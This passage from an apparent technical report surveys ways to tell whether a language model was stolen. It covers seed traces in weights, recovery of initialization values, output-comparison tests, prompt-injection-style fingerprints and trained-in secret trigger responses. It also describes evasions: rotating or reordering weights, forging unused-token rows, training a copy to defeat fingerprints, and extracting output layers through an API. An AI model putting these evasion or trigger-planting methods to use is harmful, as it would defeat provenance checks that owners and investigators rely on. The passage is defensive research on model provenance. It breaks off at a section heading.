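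To compare two models, Tong and colleagues feed both the same random lists of numbers in place of token embeddings, so no input can match text that either model has memorized. They average each model's scores over all the inputs and note the tokens with the lowest averages, because training mostly pushes wrong tokens down and leaves their relative positions fairly stable. They keep only the tokens on both models' lists, convert the scores within this set to relative probabilities, and calculate tau for each token. They then test whether these taus are higher than those calculated from tables of random numbers, and take a p-value below 0.01 to mean common descent. The method can also use the model's final list of internal numbers instead of its token scores.

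SeedPrints trained models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. Comparing models from different seeds gave p-values between 0.21 and 0.68, as expected for unrelated models. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained state gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.008 using token scores, and between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003 using the internal numbers. The p-value rounded to zero after a model trained on web text was trained further on simple children's stories. REEF, HuRef and the standard-deviation fingerprint that Yoon and colleagues applied to Pangu could not distinguish the seeds at an early stage of training. On a benchmark of 696 pairs of published models, SeedPrints was nearly perfect, about as good as the best older methods.

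The experiment supports the idea that a seed leaves a lasting mark, but its four comparisons between different seeds are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred. The test also requires white-box access, because users can't feed raw lists of numbers to a model through a public service. A thief could probably defeat the test by rotating or reordering the lists that pass between the layers, because the same random numbers would then represent a different input to the copy, unless the investigator reversed the change first.

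### Recovering the starting values themselves

SeedPrints detects a statistical trace of the starting values. In November 2026, Will DePue recovered some of the values themselves from Chinese open-weight models that companies had trained at full scale. DePue had left OpenAI earlier that year to launch a small research group called Unemployment Labs, according to Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*. He wanted to know which chips the developers had used, because the United States restricts exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. His method is also relevant to model theft.

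It relies on a quirk of PyTorch, a widely used program library for building AI models. To fill a large array with random values, PyTorch divides the work among thousands of parallel workers, called threads, on a graphics chip. Each worker draws its own sequence from a generator called Philox. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, relays DePue's simplified example: with 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 of the array, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. If positions are counted from 0 and there are N workers,

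value at position i = draw number ⌊i/N⌋ of worker (i mod N),

where ⌊i/N⌋ is the whole number of times N goes into i, and i mod N is the remainder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, each processing unit runs 2,048 threads when the array is large, which gives these layouts:

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Workers | Where the first worker's second value lands (counting from 1) |
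|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper generation | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

With the same seed, two types of chip fill the beginning of an array identically and the rest differently. The largest arrays in a big model have hundreds of millions of entries, so most of their values show which layout produced them.

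Training obscures most of the starting values but can leave some weights unchanged. The list of tokens usually includes a few that never occur in the training text, such as symbols the developer reserved for later use, and the rows of weights for these tokens can keep their exact starting values. Other weights keep only a weak correlation with their starting values, but a weak correlation over enough weights is still conclusive. If n weights have a correlation of r with a proposed set of starting values, that correlation is about r√n standard deviations from zero, the value expected by chance. For example, a correlation of 0.05 over a million weights is 50 standard deviations from zero.

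DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, calculating what the surviving values should have been for each and comparing them with the published weights. With so many attempts, some would match fairly well by luck. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from chance. That is reasonable, because a single random attempt gets that far about six times in 10¹⁶, so six trillion attempts would have a roughly 0.4 per cent chance of producing even one such match. The best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from chance. DePue then tested the recovered seeds and layouts on weights not used in the search, which guards against a fit to noise.

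The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, and all matched Blackwell layouts. For two of them, DePue also ran ordinary PyTorch on physical chips to try to reproduce the numbers. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the remaining 24 rows were strongly correlated with the chip's output and that training had partly altered the other 8. An older Hopper chip, the H100, reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that DePue tested in DeepSeek-V3 but none of the selected rows of V4-Flash. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

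A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 of Kimi K3's surviving rows. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes the result as a very high correlation, so it is less clear whether the rows matched to the last bit. Even a very high correlation would be far beyond coincidence, because each row contains thousands of numbers.

DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Financial Express quotes the report: "In every case, our method agrees with the public announcement." With no errors in 24 models, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The check mainly tests whether the method identifies the right type of chip, and how much it shows about Blackwell depends on how many of the 24 developers had used Blackwell. The evidence for the recovered seeds comes from the physical reproductions,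 which are much harder to explain in other ways.

One other chip, the AMD MI300X, produced the same layouts as the Blackwell chips when DePue switched off all but 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units. But AMD and Nvidia chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, and this difference showed that V4-Flash's values came from Nvidia chips. Of 377 surviving values on which the two makers' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia's and none matched AMD's. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models but has not excluded it. This uncertainty matters for export controls, but much less for theft, because the seed and the pattern are the same with either maker's chips.

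DePue's claim about training hardware is also more cautious than some headlines suggested. The report states that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). A developer can initialize a model on one type of chip and train it on another, and the report's estimates of how many chips each company used depend on assuming that the companies did not do this.

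Independent confirmation is still incomplete. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha cites a 14 November analysis which found that the public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard found no comment from the four developers. Still, the central claim is unusually easy to check. Anyone who can rent a B300 for an afternoon and download DeepSeek's weights can test whether the chip produces those 445 rows.

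### Comparing the recovered values with the owner's

The implications for a theft claim are inferred from these results. An owner that kept its seed could regenerate its starting values and look for them in the suspect model, or let a neutral examiner do so, without searching trillions of combinations. If the examiner recovered a different set of starting values from the main body of the suspect's weights, that would be strong evidence that the rival had not copied the owner's model, because copying weights also copies whatever remains of their initialization. K3.1-Pro, which Moonshot post-trained from K3, still has a recognizable pattern.

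Suppose that the examiner can recover starting values from the suspect model. Let ε be the probability that a copied model would nevertheless show different values from the owner's, and q the probability that an unrelated model would show the same values by coincidence. The likelihood ratios for copying against independent development are then

(1 − ε)/q if the values match, and ε/(1 − q) if they differ.

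If ε is 0.01 and q is 0.05, both invented figures, a match favours copying by about 20 to 1 and a mismatch counts against it by about 95 to 1. The value of a match depends heavily on q, and so on how the owner chose its seed. Two developers could easily both pick a conventional seed such as 42, but a coincidental match is practically impossible if the owner drew its seed at random from the 4.3 billion numbers that fit in 32 bits. Two models built from the same open-weight base would also match, whatever the seed.

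Comparing the seeds alone isn't enough. Kasanmascheff notes that DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, although neither model's chip could reproduce the other's surviving values. DeepSeek evidently kept its seed but changed chips. Someone who knew only the seeds might conclude that V4-Flash was a modified V3, but the values show that DeepSeek initialized it separately.

Either side could cheat. The weights for unused tokens have almost no effect on a model's ordinary answers, so a thief could overwrite them with values from another seed and present those values as proof of independent development. The faint correlations in the rest of the weights would be much harder to forge, so an examiner should trust them more than a few perfectly preserved rows. A dishonest accuser could recover the seed of a rival's open-weight model and claim to have used it first. The examiner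 should therefore check that the accuser's own finished weights contain traces of the same starting values.

### When the comparison fails

The comparison requires the rival's weights, because the replies of a public service contain nothing comparable to the 445 rows. Most developers of leading American models withhold their weights.

Published weights may contain no recognizable pattern, and DePue reported finding none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If DeepSeek built that model from V4-Flash, the trace can evidently disappear in ordinary development. If DeepSeek started afresh, it may have used a program or chip that arranges the values differently. A program can also generate the starting values on a computer's main processor, which leaves no graphics-chip pattern. That may be why Tong and colleagues found that a seed favoured the same tokens on different types of graphics chip. An owner that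 knew its starting values could still look for them directly, but a thief could have moved them by reordering the weights or mixed them by rotating the weights. Failing to find the owner's values is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence than finding somebody else's.

A model may also have more than one origin. Financial Express reports that Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on older weights with a Hopper pattern, and that a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later and initialized it on newer chips. A rival that attached a new component to a stolen model would produce the same mixture, so an examiner needs to test each major part of the model to avoid wrongly clearing the rival based on the new component alone.

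Like the weight comparisons, the starting values do not show whether a model was distilled. The 13 rows of Kimi K3 could help Moonshot show that it did not copy another company's weights, but they would be the same whether or not Moonshot had trained the model on Claude's answers. Tong and colleagues tested SeedPrints on a benchmark that includes distilled models among the descendants to be recognized, but a developer can start a student from an existing model's weights instead of random values. A test of initialization would then identify the model that supplied the weights, which may not be the one that supplied the answers.

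## Recognizing a model from its outputs alone

A rival accused of theft will usually offer its model only as a paid service, so the owner cannot read the suspect model's weights. But the owner can run its own model as often as it likes and see every probability the model calculates. How the owner should compare the two models depends on whether the rival has altered the weights.

### An unaltered copy

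If a thief ran the stolen model unchanged, the thief's service would give every possible answer with the same probability as the owner's model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this. The test was meant for customers who suspect that a company hosting an open-weight model has quietly altered it to save money, but an owner could use it on a suspected thief's service.

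The test collects several answers to each prompt from both models, because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random and so gives different answers each time. It compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. Let a(O,O) be the average count for two answers from the owner's model, a(S,S) the average for two from the suspect, and a(O,S) the average for one from each. The statistic is

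D = a(O,O) + a(S,S) − 2·a(O,S).

If the models are identical, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If the averages were 12, 14 and 9 (invented figures), D would be 8, which would mean that answers from different models agree less often than answers from the same one. To get a p-value, the investigator pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives a D at least as large as the real one. D is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

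Gao and colleagues prompted models with 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected continuations of up to 50 tokens. With only ten continuations per prompt, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4 per cent). It also detected further training more than half the time after just 42 steps, even when the new training text was code and the prompts were still from Wikipedia.

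This sensitivity is a drawback in a theft case, because light further training would make stolen weights register as a different model. They might register as different even without further training, since quantization, different sampling settings or programming errors can also change a model's answers. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a rival is not using stolen weights.

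Finding no difference is much more informative. The test distinguished every pair of models from different families in all simulations, although it missed about a quarter of the differences between closely related Llama models. If, for example, it reported no difference 95 per cent of the time for a true copy and 1 per cent of the time for an unrelated model, the likelihood ratio for copying against independent development would be 95. Forwarding the prompts to the owner's model would produce the same result, so the owner should also search its request logs for them.

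*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that takes only one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model that the examiner runs. The test calculates how highly the reference model ranks the token the service returned. If the two models are the same, these ranks spread evenly over the range expected by chance. An owner might prefer this test because it sends fewer requests to the rival, which may be watching for them.

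### Altered copies and a baseline of unrelated models

A thief is more likely to have trained the stolen model further. Its answers will then have changed, but they may still be closer to those of the owner's model than to any other model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test based on this idea that needs only text from the suspect model.

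An investigator sends both models short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess. A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be". For each prompt, the investigator compares only the most probable first token of each model's reply. If the service picks tokens at random, the investigator can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent first token. The similarity μ is the fraction of the T prompts on which the two models agree.

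There is no fixed value of μ that indicates copying, since unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The investigator therefore measures the suspect's agreement μᵢ with several control models that are known not to be its ancestors, and asks whether the owner's model beats all of them. For each control,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T),

where m is the average of μ and μᵢ, and a standard table converts z to a p-value. To allow for the number of comparisons, the Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test declares the suspect a derivative only if every p-value passes.

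In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the owner's model on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts:

| Control model | Agreement with the suspect | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 34% | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| C | 36% | 0.033 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below the threshold, so the test flags the suspect. If control C had agreed on 37 per cent, its p-value would have been 0.084 and the test would not have flagged the suspect. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, that p-value would fall to about 0.008 and the test would flag the suspect.

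Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of popular models from the website Hugging Face, with more than 600 models between them. Models in the first collection had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and those in the second had between 30 million and 1 billion. Precision is the share of the test's accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of actual derivatives that it found:

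| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall was 80 to 90 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy from 500 prompts by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most, though the formal guarantee no longer applied.

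Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, which is unusual for a statistical test. This happened because the p-value accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn. Using more prompts reduces the effect of that chance, and the test then picks up small but real similarities that have nothing to do with descent. An innocent developer whose model is closer to the owner's than to any of the controls will fail every time if the investigator uses enough prompts, so the share of innocent developers who fail can exceed the test's 5 per cent error rate.

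These figures are for identifying the parent from a list of models. When the investigators named one suspected parent in advance, as an owner would, precision was close to 100 per cent, partly because a false match would have to be with that particular parent by chance. But an owner usually suspects a rival because the two models already seem alike, so its suspects are not a random selection.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. With four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialized medical and coding models. An ordinary coding model can look like a copy of another coding model if none of the controls can write code. The natural controls for a frontier model are other frontier models, but there are few of them, and some may have been trained on outputs from the owner's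 model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a real derivative behaves like its parent. Zhu and colleagues had found the same with Code Llama. In such cases, the test of Nikolić and colleagues might miss a theft or wrongly flag an independently developed model, depending on which models served as controls.

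### Prompts tuned to the owner's model

The owner can also design prompts that its own model responds to in an unusual way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LLMPrint. It borrows from prompt injection, the technique of overriding a model's normal behaviour with a specially written prompt.

Each LLMPrint prompt concerns two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog". It begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by 20 tokens that usually look like nonsense. A search program replaces these tokens one at a time until the owner's model is likely to answer with one of the two words and only slightly prefers the first. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's scores for the two words, the program tries to minimize

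−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + 0.5·|z⁺ − z⁻| + max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z⁺),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, the second penalizes a large gap between the two, and the third penalizes a prompt if other tokens could crowd them out. An unrelated model has no reason to share a preference that depends on such a delicate balance. Further training will reverse some of the preferences in a derivative too, so the owner makes 300 prompts and counts how many of the 300 preferences the suspect shares. It flags the suspect if this count exceeds the average for 13 unrelated models by at least 1.64 standard deviations.

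An investigator who can see probabilities needs to send each prompt only once. Otherwise they must repeat each one about 100 times and count which word comes up more often, which adds up to 30,000 requests. Hu and colleagues report these detection rates for known derivatives:

| Owner's model | Post-trained, probabilities visible | Post-trained, text only | Quantized, probabilities visible | Quantized, text only |
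|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The rate of false alarms never exceeded 1.5 per cent. Some of the groups were small, and the group of quantized versions of Llama-3-8B had only 24 models. LLMPrint also detected at least 89 per cent of the derivatives of two larger models, Phi-4-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, in every setting, and it recognized 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with others. Most of the derivatives it missed had lost much of their general ability, as measured by standard tests, so a thief would have little use for them.

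The false-alarm rates are less reassuring than the number of models suggests. For Llama-3-8B, the 373 unrelated post-trained models were all derivatives of the other four models in the table, so they amount to far fewer than 373 independent checks. False alarms for Llama-3-8B also rose to 9.3 per cent when Hu and colleagues repeated each prompt 200 times instead of 100. More careful measurement shouldn't make unrelated models look more alike, so an owner would need to recalibrate the threshold before using LLMPrint in a new setting.

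LLMPrint also depends on secrecy. Hu and colleagues trained derivatives of Llama-3-8B to evade it, assuming attackers with three levels of knowledge. When the attacker knew the prompts and the word pairs, LLMPrint detected none of the models. It detected 16.7 per cent when the attacker knew the search settings and the opening instruction but not the word pairs, and 96.7 per cent when the attacker knew only the general method. The method is public, so an owner should at least write its own opening instruction and keep it secret. A rival could also filter out prompts that end in nonsense, although two existing filters let through 95 and 81 per cent of them.

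### What log-probabilities reveal

LLMPrint uses probabilities to save requests, but a service that returns log-probabilities may reveal something about the weights themselves. If h is the model's final list of internal numbers and W the matrix of output weights, with one row per token, the scores are Wh, and subtracting the same amount c from each of them gives the log-probabilities:

log p = Wh − c.

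There are far more tokens than internal numbers, so the log-probabilities can't vary freely. Consider an invented model with three tokens and one internal number, whose output weights are 2, 1 and −1. Its log-probabilities for two prompts would be:

| Prompt | h | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.35 | −1.35 | −3.35 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.60 | −1.10 | −2.10 |

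The gap between the second and third tokens is twice the gap between the first and second, and would be for any prompt. A model with output weights 1, 3 and 0 would have a ratio of −1.5 instead of 2. So the ratio identifies the output weights even though the service never reveals them.

The same reasoning applies to real models such as Llama-3-8B, which has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 internal numbers. The owner of such a model could take 4,097 of the service's log-probabilities for one prompt, solve for h and c, and predict the other 124,159. If the predictions were right, the service would almost certainly be using the owner's output weights. Most current models also rescale h just before multiplying it by W, which further restricts the possible log-probabilities to a curved surface inside that space.

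This is one of the few output tests that should distinguish theft from distillation. A student that starts from its own random values learns its own output weights, so it can imitate the teacher's answers closely without reproducing the exact numerical relations between thousands of improbable tokens. But a student built on the same open-weight base as the teacher might inherit those relations. If a thief trained the stolen model further, the output weights would shift a little, and the predictions would be close instead of exact. The owner would therefore have to measure how close they come for derivatives and for unrelated models.

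A rival could match the owner's output weights without stealing the model, though this is unlikely. Nikolić and colleagues cite research, including Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024), showing that outsiders can extract some parameters of commercial models through the service. A rival could in principle extract the output layer this way and build its own model around it. The owner would then have found copied weights, but only in one layer.

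The main obstacle is getting enough log-probabilities. Services that offer them often return only the top 20, and any 20 values fit some list of 4,096 internal numbers, so they can't rule any model out. The investigator would need thousands of values for the same prompt, which is possible only if the service lets customers choose which tokens to score or push chosen tokens into the top 20. A rival trying to avoid detection could also round the values, add noise to them or stop returning them.

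With only the top 20 probabilities, LLMPrint detected as many post-trained derivatives of Llama-3-8B as it did with the full list, and its detection rate for quantized derivatives fell only from 87.5 to 83.3 per cent.

### Traces of the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a test that needs only a model's outputs and works even when two models share training data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a rival that trained on the same documents would have used a different order. If the suspect model gives higher probabilities to documents from late in the owner's training run, it probably has some connection with that run.

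The paper's title compares such a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing show through the new. To look for the traces, the owner takes a random sample of n training documents and obtains the suspect model's log-probability for each. It subtracts an unrelated model's log-probability, because some documents are easier to predict than others, and then calculates the rank correlation between the results and the documents' positions in the training order. Because that order was random, the p-value is exact, as in the shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues. Unlike planting a secret response, this test doesn't require the owner to alter its model.

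Even a tiny correlation becomes conclusive over enough documents. A correlation of 0.01, for example, would reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸ with about 315,000 documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and got a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. A Pythia model trained separately on largely the same text showed almost no correlation with the order.

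Commercial services rarely report how probable they find a text that the customer supplies. The investigator could estimate this from the tokens the service chooses, at the cost of many more requests. Kuditipudi and colleagues also offer two ways to test text that the suspect has written, without any control over the prompts:

- The owner splits its training data into consecutive parts and counts how many short phrases from each part appear in the suspect's text. A derivative should repeat more phrases from the later parts. This needs several hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels.
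- The owner goes back to a version of its model saved late in training and repeats the last stretch, perhaps 1 per cent of the run, several times with the data in different orders. It then checks whether the suspect's text is more probable under the original model than under the repeats. This needs only a few hundred tokens, or about a page.

The second method would be expensive for a frontier model, because repeating the last 1 per cent of the original run ten times would cost about a tenth as much as the whole run. Its p-values are also approximate, because exact ones would require many more repeats.

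If the owner had kept the training order private, a positive result would rule out independent development and shared training data, but not distillation. A page of text can be enough to link the model that wrote it to the owner's training run, so text from the owner's model evidently carries traces of the training order, and a student trained on enough of that text might pick them up. In this respect the test is weaker than a comparison of hidden units, because a model's answers do not reveal the order of its hidden units. Whether the traces would survive distillation is an open question, since the derivatives in these experiments were fine-tuned models.

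### Frontier models and distilled students

None of these studies shows that a test can recognize an altered copy of a frontier-scale model. The largest derivatives tested had 4 billion parameters in the study by Nikolić and colleagues, 12 billion in that by Kuditipudi and colleagues, and about 20 billion in that by Hu and colleagues. Gao and colleagues used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but their test detects alterations and does not recognize the altered model. The extent of further training may be a bigger problem than size, because most of the derivatives were adaptations that people had shared online, whereas a rival laboratory could put a stolen model through months of its own post-training.

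Companies also build products around their models, with hidden instructions, document searches and filters that change the answers. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark for testing fingerprints under such conditions, and uses it to compare eight existing fingerprints, some of which need the weights. The benchmark contains 149 versions of 7 base models, made with 13 techniques. Some techniques, such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging, change the weights, while others, such as hidden instructions and retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt), do not. An owner planning to test a commercial service should pay most attention to the versions with unchanged weights, because a test that fails on those could miss even an exact copy.

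Distilled students are a more serious gap. Nikolić et al. and Hu et al. measured false alarms on models with a different ancestry, so their reported error rates don't show how often a student of the owner's model would set off the test. The Nikolić et al. test seems especially likely to flag a student, since it looks for a suspect that agrees with the owner's model more than unrelated models do, and distillation trains a student to agree with that model. A positive result might then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for theft versus distillation.

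Definitions of provenance also differ. Shao and colleagues call a model derived only if it inherits a substantial portion of the source model's learned parameters. This excludes a student model that was distilled from the source but has its own weights. The networking company Cisco, which publishes tools for tracing models, counts formal distillation as a form of provenance. An owner that reads "provenance match" in a report should check which definition the report uses before accusing anyone of theft.

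Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, provide some indirect evidence about the effect of learning from another model's output. Cisco and a company called VAIL studied Nemotron, a family of models from Nvidia. Nvidia built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own, and says which are which. It has also used text generated by Qwen as training data. Cisco compared the models' weights. VAIL instead compared vectors calculated from the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens on fixed inputs. Each company then looked at the models most similar to each Nemotron model and counted how many were Qwen models:

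| Weights that Nvidia started from | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the groups in the order that Nvidia's documentation would predict. The middle row, which covers the models Nvidia built on its own weights, is the most relevant to a theft case. These models had no more Qwen models near them than chance would produce when compared by weights, but noticeably more when compared by outputs. Chang and colleagues suggest that this might reflect Qwen's influence as a teacher or a source of training data. If so, VAIL's method responds to distillation as well as to shared weights. But they could not rule out other causes, because the group contained only ten models, with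 shares ranging from 1 to 38 per cent, and the two methods used different catalogues.

Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Among the 27 models that Nvidia did build on Qwen weights, Qwen models made up between 0 and 54 per cent of the 100 closest neighbours by outputs. The method can show a tendency across a family, but it would be unreliable evidence against a single suspected model. Cisco accepts this limitation in its own summary: "Similarity is evidence, not causal proof."

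An owner could measure how distillation affects the results by training several students on its own model's answers, starting from other companies' open-weight models or from random weights, and running every test on them alongside known derivatives. The students could also serve as control models in the test of Nikolić and colleagues, and a suspect would then have to resemble the owner's model more closely than any of them did. The comparison would be fair only if the students were trained on about as many answers as the rival might have collected, since a student trained on a few thousand would probably be easier to tell from a stolen copy than one trained on millions.

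## Secret responses planted by the owner

The output tests described so far rely on features that a model acquired by accident, and a distilled student may share some of them. An owner that prepares before any theft can instead train its model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and later send that prompt to any service it suspects. Mapmakers have similarly added fake streets to catch anyone who copies their maps.

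A planted fingerprint has a clear advantage over an intrinsic one because laboratories that work independently may end up with similar models, but they have no reason to arrive at an answer that one of them picked at random. A planted fingerprint also differs from a text watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's writing to recognize the text later. The fingerprint identifies the model and normally stays hidden until someone sends the right prompt.

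### Training in a response

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The owner prepares ten questions, which can be strings of random tokens or sensible questions that hardly anyone would ask. The owner also lists 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function, a public formula whose results nobody can control, then determines the reply to each question. This makes it hard for a dishonest claimant to pass off a model's existing answers as planted ones.

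The owner trains its model on these pairs until it gives every chosen reply with a probability of at least 90 per cent. To protect the model's other abilities, the training minimizes

L = L₁ + λL₂,

where L₁ falls as the chosen replies become more probable, L₂ measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from the original's, and λ sets the balance between them. Some training examples surround the secret question with random tokens or add instructions about style, so that the reply still appears if a company wraps its customers' prompts in instructions of its own. In tests on four open models with up to 13 billion parameters, the probability of the chosen replies rose from almost zero to between 93.8 and 100 per cent. Heavy further training weakened the marks, but they survived in most cases.

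Suppose that an unrelated model gives the chosen reply to any one secret prompt with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of at least k matches in n prompts is

P = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from n. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave the chosen reply less than once in 1,000 times, so they set q to 0.001. The table compares such a model with a stolen copy that further training has damaged, leaving a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of the right reply to each of ten prompts:

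| Matches in ten prompts | Unrelated model | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| At least 2 | 4.5 in 100,000 | 85% |
| At least 3 | 1.2 in 10 million | 62% |
| At least 5 | 2.5 in 10 trillion | 15% |

Russinovich and colleagues require two matches. Even for the damaged copy, that result is about 19,000 times as likely under copying as under independent development.

The calculation is easy to misuse. If the investigator sent each prompt 100 times and counted a single correct reply as a match, an unrelated model would pass about one time in four. The matches may also not be independent, because a model that begins every answer with "Sure" will match every prompt whose chosen reply is "Sure". Sending the suspect model similar prompts with no planted reply would reveal such a habit.

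### Why an owner needs thousands of marks

When an owner sends its secret prompts to a rival's service, the rival can record and block them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that, in the worst case, each prompt becomes public and useless after one test. An owner that expects to test many services over several years needs many prompts. But training a model to give absurd replies to hundreds of sensible prompts damages it, and with an earlier method the damage became significant after 256 such replies.

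One solution is to plant replies that are uncommon but still make sense. For each prompt, the owner ranks the possible next tokens by the probability its model gives them. The owner skips the most probable tokens, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For example, after "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", a model would normally continue with "in", but the planted continuation begins "as enzymes".

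Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such marks in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance on six standard tests, though some other models lost about 5 per cent of their scores. With 1,024 marks, the average score was 61.1, compared with 55.8 when the planted replies were random words. They then fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a public collection of example instructions and answers. In the model with 1,024 marks, 77 per cent survived. In the model with 8,192, more than 60 per cent survived, or about 4,900 marks. Fine-tuning on more data erased more marks, and a rival laboratory's post-training would be far more extensive than this.

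Sensible replies are weaker evidence one by one, because an unrelated model might give them too. The random choice puts a limit on this. If the owner picks each reply from w candidates and keeps its choices secret, no model made without access to the marks can be expected to match more than one in w of them, even if it closely resembles the owner's. The probability of at least k matches in n prompts is then

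P ≤ exp(−(2/n)(k − n/w)²).

With three candidate replies per prompt, an unrelated model has up to a 0.24 chance of matching at least six of ten planted replies, so six matches are too weak to serve as proof. For 60 matches in 100 prompts, the limit falls to about 7 in 10 million. This is a cautious figure because most of the unrelated models that Nasery and colleagues examined gave most of the planted replies a probability below 10 per cent. If each test uses up 100 prompts, 24,576 planted prompts would last for about 245 tests.

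An owner with a large supply of marks can also plant a different set in each copy it hands out, to find out whose copy leaked. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and about 500 marks in each, this method nearly always identified at least one of the sources, even when the holders of three copies worked together to avoid being identified.

A determined thief may still defeat the marks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports an attack that suppressed all 16 marks of this type in a model while reducing the model's performance by less than 5 per cent. Planting thousands of marks instead would help only if the attack missed some of them.

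### Suspects who control the service

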